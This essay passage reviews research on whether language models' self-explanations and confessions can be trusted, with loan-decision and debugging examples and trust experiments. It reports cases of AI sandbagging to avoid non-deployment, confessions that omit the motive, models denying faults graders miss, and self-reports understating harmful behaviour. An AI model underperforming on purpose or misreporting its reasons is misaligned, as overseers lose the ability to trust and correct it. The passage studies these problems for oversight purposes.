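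The argument works better for admissions than for denials. A grader can check a specific fault the model admits, but it would have to examine the whole answer to confirm that there was no fault. A model that had learned which faults graders overlook could deny them without being penalized. OpenAI chose tests that would provoke bad answers, and these tests may not give a model much reason to lie in its confession.

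Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Afterwards, the model was generally more likely to state that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the prompt warned that the developers wouldn't deploy the model if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it was trying to stay below the limit. The researchers call these cases borderline, but the confessions leave out the motive, which is the important part for someone who wants an explanation.

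Confessions were also often less useful than the chain of thought for detecting whether a hint had influenced an answer, unsurprisingly, since following a hint doesn't necessarily break an instruction. The researchers add that a model might confess honestly to whatever it is asked about but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

### Explanations as hypotheses

Someone can also use an explanation without believing it, by treating the stated reason as a guess about what to test.

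*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work models' guesses about their own decisions can save. In the study, three models decided whether two records, such as two listings for a camera, described the same thing. They also proposed edits that should reverse their decisions. Edits to individual words did so 62% to 78% of the time on average, depending on the model and prompt. The models also ranked the parts of a record by importance, but these rankings changed considerably with the prompt.

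The researchers then combined these unreliable explanations with systematic testing. Their method asks the model for an explanation in three ways, selects the parts of the records that the model names most often, and changes only those parts to see which ones affect the answer. The resulting explanations were about as good as those from a full search and took as little as a tenth of the computation. But if the model never names the true cause, the method may never test it. A bank could use this method to explain ordinary rejections with much less computation and still fail to detect that religion influenced some decisions.

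The tests themselves can mislead. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that a model may give different answers to the same prompt. The bank should therefore repeat each test and include some irrelevant edits. If reformatting an address reverses the decision as often as raising the income does, the test hasn't confirmed that income mattered.

A decision may also have more than one cause. If low income and high debt would each have been enough for a rejection, raising the income alone won't reverse the decision, even though income was a real reason. If raising the income does reverse it, religion may still have contributed, because the model might have approved someone of another religion on the original income. To find out, the bank has to vary religion too, whether or not the explanation mentions it.

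Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations partly by their actionability, or how well they help people make decisions and take effective action. An explanation could be perfectly accurate but too technical for a loan applicant to use. They regard actionability as an addition to faithfulness, not a substitute. Their warning against acting on unfaithful explanations fits an applicant who spends a year raising their income because a rejection letter wrongly listed it as the reason. It applies less to an engineer who tests whether income mattered, since a wrong explanation wastes only the minute the test takes.

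When an explanation omits the cause, researchers may need many tests to find it. A form with 40 fields allows 40 single changes and 780 pairs of changes, and each test needs several runs. For other claims, no test can isolate the stated cause. Suppose a model's explanation for refusing a request is that the request was dangerous. Rewriting the request to make it safer also changes its wording and topic, and perhaps whether the model treats it as a test. Researchers would then have to examine the model's internal computation, and the tools for doing that are also unreliable.

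### Whether people notice wrong answers

An explanation is useful as a hypothesis only if people remember that it may be wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, and assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The rates at which people accepted wrong answers can be calculated from the published accuracy figures.

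| What people saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and supporting explanation | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and supporting explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures don't clearly support this. People made as many correct judgements with full reasoning as with arguments on both sides, and full reasoning increased their acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones. With only about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each condition, even the gap between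 accepting 47% and 58% of them could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers in every condition.

A larger experiment gives better evidence that explanations can do harm. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones.

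People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The evidence for this is weaker, because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. If the effect is real, developers who make explanations more coherent without making the answers more accurate may remove a useful warning.

These studies measured trust in a model's answers rather than belief in its account of its reasons. In the study by Palod and colleagues, one model gave the answers and another wrote the supporting explanations. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) comes closer to the bank's problem because it tested whether people noticed flaws in the reasoning. It found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. A loan officer who agrees with a rejection may therefore be the least likely to question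 the reason for it. The bank would do better to make testing a fixed part of its procedure than to rely on officers becoming suspicious.

### How much error different uses can tolerate

Explanations that are often wrong can still be useful for debugging. Suppose an engineer has 40 possible causes of a fault and can test each one. Testing them in random order takes 20.5 tests on average. If the engineer starts with the cause given in the model's explanation, and the explanation is right half the time, the average falls to 11. If it is right only a fifth of the time, the average is 17. The explanation saves work as long as it is right more than once in 40 times, though an experienced engineer's own first guess might be better.

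When an applicant contests a bank's decision, the average error rate of the model's explanations matters less than whether this one is right. The bank can run dozens of tests on a single file if it has kept the version of the model that made the decision. It should test whether the stated reason affected the decision, and whether any legally protected characteristics did.

Contested explanations may be wrong more often than the rest, because people are more likely to dispute a reason that doesn't fit their circumstances. The test described earlier reduced the error rate from 10% to 2.3%. If 30% of contested explanations are wrong, the same test would reduce the error rate only to about 8%. That may be too high for a bank that has to defend each decision to a regulator.

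A model's denial is strong evidence that it has no harmful motive only if the model would almost always admit to having one. If a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has such a motive, and the model would admit it 25% of the time, a denial lowers the chance only to about 0.8%. To lower it to 0.01%, the model would have to admit such a motive about 99% of the time. By the usual sample-size arithmetic, showing this would take about 300 known cases without a miss, all involving models that really had harmful motives and some reason to hide them. Asking one model 300 times would not be enough, because a model that conceals a motive once will probably do so again.

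Current models seem far from this standard. In the experiments in *Strangers to Themselves*, models' direct reports of how they would behave had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they did, and the reports understated the models' harmful behaviour. Most of the understatement disappeared when the models were asked about AI assistants in general.

An admission of a harmful motive would still be worth investigating. With the same 1% starting chance and a 1% rate of false admissions, an admission would raise the chance that the model has such a motive to about 20%. Four in five investigations would find nothing, but that would probably be less harmful to a developer than ignoring the admissions that are true.
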